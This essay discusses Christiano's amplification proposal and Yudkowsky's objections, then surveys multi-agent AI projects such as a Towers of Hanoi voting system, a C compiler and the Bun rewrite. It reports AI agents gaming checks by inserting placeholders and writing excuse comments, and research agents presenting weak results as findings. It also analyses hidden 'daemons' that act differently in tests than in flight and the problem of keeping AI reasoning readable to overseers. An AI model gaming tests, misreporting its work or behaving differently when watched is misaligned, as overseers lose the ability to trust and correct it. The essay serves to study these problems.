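In reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano says he never relied on good parts making a good whole. He thinks an organisation turns against its overseer only if optimisation pushes it that way. Optimisation here means searching through many possibilities and keeping whatever scores best. He wants to start with weak workers who contain no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without introducing any, and repeat.

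This is why adding up packets of exhaust is harmless. Even if eighty billion people did it, they would not produce a system with goals of its own. Yudkowsky's example of a dangerous organisation, however, does contain a search. If the organisation is large enough to run a system much smarter than its workers, and that system tries to maximise their approval, he expects it to manipulate them. Christiano agreed that this would bring them back to the original problem.

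One commenter accused him of wilful blindness, since even ordinary employees pursue their own interests at their employer's expense. Christiano answered that removing the pressure was his goal, and he hadn't claimed to have done it. Employees also have an evolutionary history that pushes them to look after themselves. He named three kinds of pressure that he was still struggling with:

- The workers may have to optimise deliberately to keep up with competitors, and may not be able to control the result.
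- Ideas that are good at spreading may take over. A note that tells every reader to copy it could fill the shared memory whether or not it is true.
- Some workers may, at random or in unusual situations, start to plan towards harmful ends.

Building up knowledge without any optimisation is hard, especially for people who use search where an expert would use insight. The students who made a wheel roll faster without understanding it did so by keeping the settings that scored well. That was harmless, because the score measured what the researchers wanted and a wheel, unlike a program, can't make plans. Selection is therefore more dangerous when workers are choosing among programs.

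The commenter who brought up Go thought this changed the question. In his view, if the workers faithfully carry out their duties, it makes no difference whether they are good people. The outcome depends on whether someone chose the right search method and the right test for its results, and he thought choosing them was probably as hard as the original problem. Another reader understood Christiano similarly. On this reading, the workers' good intentions ensure only that nobody sabotages the work by, say, looking for the worst possible answer. The rest of the safety comes from people who have thought carefully in advance about how the workers should act.

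If these readers are right, the rocket serves the intentions of whoever wrote the procedures, as far as those writers foresaw what the procedures would do. De Prony could have accepted that, because he and his colleagues wrote their own procedures. In the rocket question, workers who don't know calculus have to discover many of the procedures themselves.

### Can workers check a program they don't understand?

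The shared memory may come to contain calculations that work for reasons nobody knows. Christiano discussed cases where workers can run a theory and see that it predicts well, but can't break it into parts they understand. He worried that such a theory might be an "optimization daemon", a program with its own aims that predicts well because that helps it stay in use.

He thought the organisation could still use a theory like this. A daemon has to think about how to subvert the system, and those thoughts must be somewhere in the program. The workers don't need to understand why the theory predicts well, as long as they can find out whether it is doing anything harmful. Perhaps they can split up that question even if they couldn't split up the original one.

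Suppose a search has produced a program that steers the rocket. It is a list of rules that the workers can read but can't explain. They might check it like this:

```
"Is this steering program working against us?"
 |
 |-- "What does it read?"                  the tilt, the speed, and
 |                                         whether the clamps are closed
 |
 |-- "What does it need each one for?"
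 |     |-- "The tilt?"                     to correct it
 |     |-- "The speed?"                    to judge how hard to push
 |     |-- "The clamps?"                   nobody knows
 |
 |-- "Does it act differently if we
      fake the signal from the clamps?"    yes
```

The clamps hold the rocket down during tests, so this program can distinguish a test from a flight. It could steer well in tests and badly in the air. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with similar software, which detected official emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust properly only while they lasted. Researchers at West Virginia University found the extra pollution by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads, without reading the software.

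So the workers can become suspicious without any calculus. They will find it harder to tell whether the program is harmless. The program may keep a running total of the tilt to correct a small lean that persists. While the clamps are closed, swivelling the engine can't straighten the rocket, so the total keeps growing. With ten readings a second, a lean of 0.2 degrees adds up to 10 in five seconds. If the program swivels the engine by a tenth of a degree for each unit, it will have swivelled the engine a full degree by the time the clamps open. A good program therefore stops adding to the total while the clamps are closed.

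That running total is an integral. Workers need only simple addition to follow the explanation if somebody offers it, but someone who has never heard of the problem is unlikely to come up with the explanation alone. Workers could reject every program they can't clear, but they would then reject this one, which is better than a program that ignores the clamps.

The workers also have to make sure that the program does nothing else with the signal. Yudkowsky calls this the "X-and-only-X" problem. His example is a program that solves a Rubik's Cube and also uses the computer's memory to transmit mobile-phone signals. Anybody can check that it solves the cube. A worker reading the code might notice that it writes to memory in an odd rhythm, but she would have to know some physics to realise that this can send a message.

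Workers can search a list of rules for every line that uses the clamp signal and check each one separately. In a neural network, the signal may mix with all the other readings across millions of numbers, so there may be no such line to find. Christiano hoped to deal with this through "informed oversight", in which a smarter system judges a weaker one and can see its inner workings. He also wanted ways to find the situations in which a system is most likely to behave badly, or to prove that it won't. He considered both problems hard, and said that if Yudkowsky convinced him that either was impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed.

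Christiano thought the checking would eventually end, even though the checkers may need a large search of their own, which might produce another daemon to check. To understand a daemon's thoughts, the workers need only the kinds of search that the daemon uses to make sense of the world, and these should be easier than the search that found it. Suppose the workers tried a trillion programs, and the winner considers a million plans when it runs. Checking it might take a search through a million plans, and checking the result of that search might take a search through a thousand. After a few rounds, a person can read what is left.

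This is a fairly good argument about sabotage, because a saboteur has to plan and the workers can look for the planning. It depends on the workers being able to recognise a plan, which Christiano assumes. It doesn't help much with honest mistakes. A steering program that doesn't account for propellant sloshing in the tanks has no hidden aims, so it would pass a perfect check for daemons. The workers would need to know the missing physics to see what was wrong with it.

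### What an executive can see

In most organisations, somebody understands the plan but not every detail. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, signing as Eli, wrote that ordinary bureaucracies broadly do turn against the people they are supposed to serve, but only moderately. A company can do things no individual could, yet it doesn't seem accurate to say that its employees are blindly running a program they don't understand. Eli thought companies avoid the worst outcomes because their executives understand the whole picture fairly well and rely on middle managers to make sure nothing terrible is happening in any department.

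An overseer of the rocket could know about as much as an executive does.

| Part of the project | What she can follow | What she has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Cargo and route | What the rocket carries and where it goes | That nothing else is on board |
| Speed | That the stages together reach the speed an orbit needs | The measured exhaust speed |
| Engine | How many test firings went well | Why the burning stays even |
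| Steering program | What it can read and control | Why its rules keep the rocket upright |
| Links between parts | Which teams have talked to each other | That they asked the right questions |
| Launch rules | When the team has to stop the countdown | That the limits are in the right place |

The middle column covers most of what separates a satellite launcher from a missile. Yudkowsky's workers can't tell whether their mathematics is for good or evil, but someone who knows the rocket's cargo, its route and who can send it commands usually can. That seems a substantial answer to the Chinese Room Bureaucracy, at least for a rocket. A hidden aim or an honest mistake could still go unnoticed in the right-hand column.

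Executives also depend on the information that reaches them. On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its boosters advised against launching below 53 °F (12 °C) because they worried that the cold would make the rubber seals too stiff. Their managers overruled them, and according to the commission that investigated the accident, the officials who made the final decision didn't know about the original advice. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, later put a piece of the rubber in ice water in front of the press and showed that it was slow to spring back. The officials could have understood this problem quickly if someone had told them about it.

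Workers who are copies of one person have no careers to protect, so they should have less reason to hold back bad news. They may still leave it out because they don't know that it matters.

Instructions can also be distorted as they pass down through layers of workers. If each layer passes on the overseer's wishes correctly 99% of the time, the wishes survive 100 layers intact only 37% of the time. Zhu accepts in the FAQ that such distortion would happen. Christiano therefore wants his assistants to be "corrigible" as well as well-intentioned. In Zhu's description, corrigibility includes being extremely cautious about whether they are really helping and habitually checking with the overseer when they are unsure.

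With a rocket, the assistants may struggle to ask a question she can answer. "Should the program ignore the running total while the clamps are closed?" would mean nothing to her. She can answer "Should we carry 50 kilograms less cargo to make the rocket steadier?" without calculus, because it is about what she wants. But to ask questions like that, an assistant has to know which technical choices affect things she cares about.

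Eli also argued that companies don't do worse partly because small teams have little power, and expected the same in Christiano's proposal. That may be true early on, when each worker has only a few weak assistants. But another commenter pointed out that in later rounds every assistant can use the previous round's assistants, which together can do a great deal. If the assistants cared even slightly about their own happiness, they might trade favours, and the whole bureaucracy could become corrupt.

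### Does decomposition need HCH to be good?

Christiano's replies to Yudkowsky already relied less on the workers' good intentions than on understanding what goes on inside a model. He had once suggested training a very large set of predictors, so that disagreements among them would expose the dishonest ones. By 2018 he was quite pessimistic about doing this efficiently and more hopeful about verification and making models transparent. According to Zhu's FAQ, Christiano was then working more on getting comprehensible descriptions of a model's thinking than on any other part of the research. His 2021 work with Cotra and Xu on eliciting what a model knows continued in that direction.

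Rohin Shah, who summarised the exchange in his *Alignment Newsletter*, was most worried by Yudkowsky's objections that people may be unable to split up many important tasks and that imperfect imitations of humans may not be safe. He was somewhat optimistic about informed oversight if researchers had strong tools for seeing inside a model, but much less so if they also needed formal verification, which he thought unlikely to work for very large systems.

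In 2023 Christiano remarked that the case for decomposition need not depend on HCH being good. That version of the case requires much less of the workers than the original hope did. Someone can doubt that an enormous tree of people would be wise or kind and still prefer a system that works in small, readable steps. Suppose one company trains a single model to produce rocket designs and rewards it when the rockets fly. Another uses a team of models that write down their plans, divide the work in plain English and pass the results to one another. The second company's overseer can read why the team added a signal from the clamps, have another model criticise the reason, and cut off the signal if nobody can defend it.

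She gains from this only if the notes give the real reasons. If the second company also rewards its team solely for rockets that fly, the reward does not specifically favor accurate notes, and a shorthand that no human can read may work better. The company would have to reward readable work even when it produces a slightly worse rocket.

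## Do AI workers that already know calculus settle the question?

A language model learns calculus before anyone gives it a job, because it is trained on enormous amounts of text, including textbooks. Every copy starts with what the original learned, so even a copy that runs for only a minute can use calculus, while a person who lives for one day doesn't have time to take a 150-hour calculus course.

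If AI workers already know calculus, it is much more plausible that they could design a rocket with very little time each. But that doesn't show they could have built up the knowledge themselves, because they learned it from textbooks that people wrote.

### How the model was supposed to learn

In the original scheme, the trained model would learn from what the organisation had worked out. In their 2018 experiments, Christiano and colleagues started with models that had not been trained on any text. One of their toy problems, which shows how knowledge could build up from there, requires the model to find distances on what amounts to a map with 64 junctions and 128 one-way streets.

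The hand-written algorithm that stood in for the human could look up single streets but not routes. It might need to find the first junction on the shortest route from A to B.

1. It asks the model for a junction.
2. It gets a second candidate, which is either another guess from the model or a random neighbour of A.
3. It checks that a street leads from A to each of them.
4. If both pass, it asks the model how far each one is from B and picks the closer.

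The model then trains on the answers. At first its distances are useless, but the algorithm can check directly whether B is next to A, so the model soon learns one-street trips. It can then help choose the right first junction for two-street trips, and later for longer ones. The model gradually accumulates knowledge of the whole map, although the algorithm never deals with more than a few junctions at a time.

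If this worked for rockets, early rounds might teach the model the momentum rule and later rounds the packet sums. A new worker could then ask the model for both instead of studying them. But the model wouldn't store the workers' questions, and Christiano and colleagues note that it may end up solving problems in a completely different way from the workers who taught it.

They also expected that imitating a human on realistic tasks might take a high-quality language model. Such models now exist, but they have already learned calculus in training. Asked how much speed a rocket gains, one can immediately give the formula with the logarithm. The overseer gets the right formula, but no workers derived it for her, and she can't check it any better than if a physicist had given it to her.

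### A million moves without a mistake

Workers who know the subject can still make careless mistakes, and a large organisation gives them many chances to do so. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, you move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets 999 out of 1,000 moves right would make about a thousand mistakes.

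*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) gave each move to new workers. Each worker was a fresh call to gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. It received the current arrangement of the disks, the previous move and a description of the strategy. It then wrote down the next move and the resulting arrangement. The workers in Hubinger's first complexity proof do much the same.

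At least three workers did each move, and a move won once it was three votes ahead of any other. The system threw away answers that were very long or badly formatted, since the workers who gave them had often become confused. Suppose each worker is right with probability p, and everyone who is wrong picks the same wrong move. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the chance of getting all s moves right is

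1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)ˢ

If p is 0.999 and k is 3, the chance of solving the whole puzzle is about 99.9%. The real run finished without an error, although one move took 18 rounds of voting.

This is strong evidence that workers who each take one tiny step can carry out a very long procedure. But the researchers put the procedure into every prompt. They distinguish carrying out a plan from coming up with one, and mostly leave coming up with plans to future work. In a small preliminary test, they had workers propose ways to split up a long multiplication and vote on the proposals. They call the results promising.

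Voting helps only if the right answer is the most popular one. If each worker has a 40% chance of being right, requiring a three-vote lead lowers the chance of a right answer to about 23%, and a ten-vote lead lowers it to 2%. If most workers mistakenly divide every packet of exhaust by the rocket's launch mass, the wrong formula will win, and more voting will make this more certain. Later workers who see only the current state of the work would have no reason to go back. *LEAD* (2026), which tests one-step workers on this puzzle and on Checkers Jumping, is about what it calls a "no-recovery bottleneck".

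Meyerson and colleagues think that showing each worker only one step could make AI safer, because the worker has little scope to do harm and is easy to audit. Yudkowsky's complaint about the Chinese Room Bureaucracy was that a worker who sees so little can't notice harm either.

### Models that divide up the work themselves

The Hanoi workers never had to decide how to split the problem. In *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025), the model makes that decision. It sees only the text's length and beginning before it writes a short program that cuts the text into pieces, sends them to helpers and combines the answers. This puts Ought's idea of pointers into practice, since the model can pass a chapter to a helper without reading it.

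In the hardest test, the model has to compare nearly every pair of entries in a text of about 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words). GPT-5 can read more than eight times that much at once, but it scored 0.1 out of 100 when it read the text in the ordinary way. Other questions were about large collections of computer code.

| How GPT-5 worked | Comparing pairs of entries | Questions about code |
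|---|---|---|
| Read the text directly | 0.1 | 24 |
| Wrote a program, with no helpers | 43.9 | 58 |
| One level of helpers | 58.0 | 62 |
| Two levels | 65.5 | 66 |
| Three levels | 76.0 | 58 |

Writing a program accounts for most of the improvement. Helpers added a good deal more on the pairs test, which splits into many small comparisons, but a third level made results worse on the code test. The pairs test has only 20 questions, so some of the differences could be luck.

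Zhang and colleagues also trained a much smaller model on 1,000 selected records of a large model working in this way. Its typical score rose by 28%, even though the records came from unrelated tasks. In amplification, the second model, H′, has to learn to split questions by watching the human. This result suggests that fairly few examples can teach a model a lot about splitting. But the examples came from another model rather than a human, and cutting a long text into pieces is much easier than seeing where a rocket's design can be cleanly divided.

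*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies a version even closer to a question tree. Each helper works on its subproblem in a fresh context, may call further helpers, and returns only its answer, not its working, to whoever asked.

### Two thousand sessions on a compiler

A large piece of software is more like a rocket, because its parts have to fit together. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes a project at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Carlini asked 16 copies of Claude to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote about 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. Their compiler could build a working version of the Linux operating system.

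Each session began with no memory of the earlier ones. The agents had no manager and communicated only through a shared store of code and notes. An agent claimed a job by leaving a small file that named the job, then did the work, merged its changes with everyone else's and removed the file. Carlini told the agents to keep detailed notes on their progress, and when stuck they often kept a list of what they had already tried.

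This is a lot like shared-memory HCH and Ought's programming relay, but the agents had much longer turns than the relay players, and better tests. An agent that knew nothing about the state of the project could run the tests, find one that failed and start on it. Carlini says most of his effort went into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment, and that the tests need to be nearly perfect, or the agents will solve the wrong problem.

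The method stopped working when the agents tried to build Linux, because that is one enormous job. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini, rather than the agents, solved this problem. He used GCC, an established compiler, to build most of Linux, and gave the new compiler only a random selection of the files. If the result failed to run, the fault had to involve those files, so each agent could work on a different bug.

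An organisation inventing the first rocket couldn't do the same, because it has no working rocket in which to swap one new part at a time.

The finished compiler passed 99% of most test suites, but its output ran more slowly than GCC's did with every optimisation turned off. Towards the end, new features kept breaking old ones. The agents also failed to write one small piece that Linux needs to start on ordinary PCs. Their version was over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32, so the compiler uses GCC for that piece. Chris Lattner, who has built several well-known compilers, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. One of his main points, according to Willison (2026) in *The Claude C Compiler*, was that AI now automates writing code, which makes design and judgment more important.

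### Half a million lines in eleven days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes an even larger project. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, and joined Anthropic when it bought Bun in December 2025. Bun was 535,496 lines of code in the programming language Zig. Sumner wanted to move it to Rust, a language that prevents many of the memory errors that had been common in Bun, and estimated that a small team would need a year.

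Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate each common pattern, and Claude wrote the results into a guide. He had agents list how long the program must keep each piece of data in memory, then tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. One agent translated a file. Two others, who saw only the new code and not the translator's reasoning, had to look for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth made the corrections. At times 64 agents worked at once.

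The translated code did not work at first. The agents worked through about 16,000 errors that prevented it from compiling, and then through the failing tests. Bun's test suite makes about a million checks, and it worked equally well on the new version because people had written it in a third language. All the tests passed by the eleventh day. Willison (2026) later found the names of 563 Rust files in his copy of Anthropic's coding tool, which suggests that the new version was already in wide use.

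Sumner spent most of those days reading the agents' output. He had asked the agents to make the code compile, and some of them replaced functions that caused errors with placeholders. They also began to write long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner recognised these comments as excuses, which someone with less experience might have missed. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behaviour stopped within hours.

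Sumner had gained that experience slowly. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, recalls that Sumner joined the Zig community about five years earlier, took on problems he wasn't yet equipped to solve, with mediocre results, and learned a great deal from them.

All four systems had help that the people in the rocket question would lack.

| System | Who chose the method | What checked the work | Where the expertise came from |
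|---|---|---|---|
| Towers of Hanoi | The researchers, in every prompt | Votes among the workers | A known solution to the puzzle |
| Recursive language models | The model, for each text | Researchers' answer keys, afterwards | The model's training |
| C compiler | The agents, within Carlini's outline | Existing test suites and GCC | The model's training, and Carlini's |
| Bun | Sumner and Claude, in the guide | A million checks, and reviewing agents | The old program, and Sumner's years on it |

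### Six days on an open question

Agents do much worse when nobody can give them a test to pass. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two machine-learning papers that were not yet public. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls, additional money for experiments, and full access to the web. The original researchers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

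The agents did all the engineering without human help. The graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They said the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence and the choice of data and experiments was unprincipled.

The agents proposed directions very similar to those the original researchers had taken, so a lack of ideas was not the main problem. But they tested these ideas on small datasets they had assembled by hand or generated artificially, got negative results, and presented those as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours, about 7% of the time they had, and neither fundamentally changed course afterward. They finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

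Kirgis and colleagues also told the agents to send their drafts to AI reviewers. In dozens of rounds, no review recommended acceptance, and the reviews raised many of the problems that the human graders later raised. The agents added caveats to their papers and carried on. So the organisation as a whole had discovered that its research was poor, but the agents in charge of the research didn't act on this. A rocket team could fail in the same way if a worker reports that the propellant may slosh and the designers note the risk without changing the design.

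The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question, and there were only two papers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to test more papers and newer models, which may do better. Their agents weren't organised as a large question tree, and splitting the research more carefully might have caught some of these mistakes.

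In the software projects, similar models could produce 100,000 lines of working code when tests showed them what was wrong, but on open questions they stopped early and failed to work out what a good answer would require. Designing a rocket needs both kinds of work. A test stand can show that an engine is unstable, but the agents would still have to decide what to investigate next.

### What beginners can do with a model

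In all of these projects, an expert set up or judged the work, but the overseer in the rocket question is a beginner. Two studies from 2026 measured how much a language model helps beginners in biology.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. Four people with the models (5.2%) completed the core series of laboratory tasks, compared with five without them (6.6%). The trial found no benefit from the models, but with so few completions it can't rule out a moderate one. Later models may also be more helpful than the mid-2025 ones tested.

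Beginners did better when all the work was on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. In several tests, they scored close to or above experts or the models working alone.

The difference between the studies may be due to manual skill, as with Vincenti's riveters, but the tasks differed in other ways too. The 17% is also worrying for an overseer. It is more than three times 5%, but people with a model's help still got about five answers in six wrong. An overseer who did no better, and couldn't tell which answers were wrong, would build the wrong rocket most of the time.

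### A model that has never read about calculus

To test the original question with AI, researchers would need clever workers that have never come across calculus. They could train a model only on text that predates calculus, or on modern text with everything about calculus removed. They would then see whether the workers could rediscover it.

Some researchers have begun to train language models on old text. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) uses GPT-1914, a small model trained on 26.5 billion tokens from books published between 1880 and 1914. It was much better than a modern model at imitating the style of the period, but its writing made less sense. One passage about photography included the phrase "the exposure must not exceed one second at least". A model that writes like this would probably fail to discover calculus, but its failure would be weak evidence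 that calculus is hard to discover.

Success would be hard to interpret as well, because later knowledge can leak in. A library may date a book to 1890 even though the copy has an introduction from 1950. If one token in a million came from such additions, 26.5 billion tokens would include about 26,500 later tokens, or some 20,000 words, which is enough for a short introduction to calculus.

*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests whether later text leaked into the training data of TypewriterLM, a model meant to be trained only on text up to 1913. The researchers wrote a question about each of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A historical model that correctly answers questions about events after its cut-off date was probably trained on later text. The researchers also measured how well such models predict descriptions of the events. The predictions get worse around the cut-off date and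 stay worse afterwards, as expected if the models weren't trained on later text.

A 1913 cutoff is far too late for the rocket question, because calculus was over two centuries old by then and the Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had published the formula for a rocket's gain in speed in 1903. That cutoff would suit paulfchristiano's more ambitious example better, since Einstein completed general relativity in 1915. To exclude calculus, the text would have to stop before 1684, when Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz published the first paper on it, and people had printed far less by then.

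Removing calculus from modern text would leave the model much more to learn from. But ideas from calculus appear well beyond mathematics. An economics textbook discusses the cost of making one more car, and a computer game moves a falling ball in many tiny steps. Leaving these in would give the model strong hints, while removing everything influenced by calculus would also remove most of physics and engineering.

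The easiest approach is to ask a modern model to pretend it lacks certain knowledge. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) tests prompts that tell a model its memory ends on the last day of a given year and that it has never learned anything later. This is a weak substitute for a model that really lacks the knowledge, just as engineers who promise not to use calculus would be a weak substitute for people who never learned it. The engineers would avoid the word "integral", but they would already know to cut the burn into small packets.

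The closest thing to a successful rediscovery comes from chemistry. For *MOOSE-Chem* (2024), three doctoral students divided each of 51 papers from leading journals into its background, the ideas that inspired it and its hypothesis. The system used a model whose training data ended before the papers appeared online. It started from the background, searched for useful ideas in several steps, combined them and ranked the hypotheses. It largely recovered the main innovation of many of the papers.

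One difficulty in Yudkowsky's challenge is that the workers have to find the right pair of facts among millions. A model that has read a great deal of chemistry can apparently guess which combinations are worth trying, but only because it has read the chemistry. These hypotheses were one step beyond what the model had read, whereas people who know only arithmetic are many steps away from a rocket.

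A closer test would need several rounds. In each round, researchers could give a model that doesn't know calculus a budget of a million calls, let its copies share a memory, and then train the model on whatever they found. They could compare this team of copies with a single copy that has the same total time to think. If the team got to calculus and the single copy didn't, that would be evidence that an organisation can build up knowledge that none of its members could build up alone. Nobody seems to have run an experiment like this yet.

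The team would also have to know when it had succeeded. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) approaches this with a statistical method for estimating how much remains unseen. If you watch 100 birds and eight of them belong to species you saw only once, there is about an 8% chance that the next bird will belong to a new species. The paper similarly uses facts that appear exactly once in a model's training data to estimate how much room the model has to produce statements that aren't in that data. Some of those statements will be discoveries and others plausible falsehoods, and the mathematics doesn't fully separate the two.

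The workers in a rediscovery test can't look up the answer as the researchers can, so if they propose a hundred new rules about changing quantities, they have to find the good ones by calculation or experiment. Training the model on the bad ones would pass the mistakes on to every worker in the next round.
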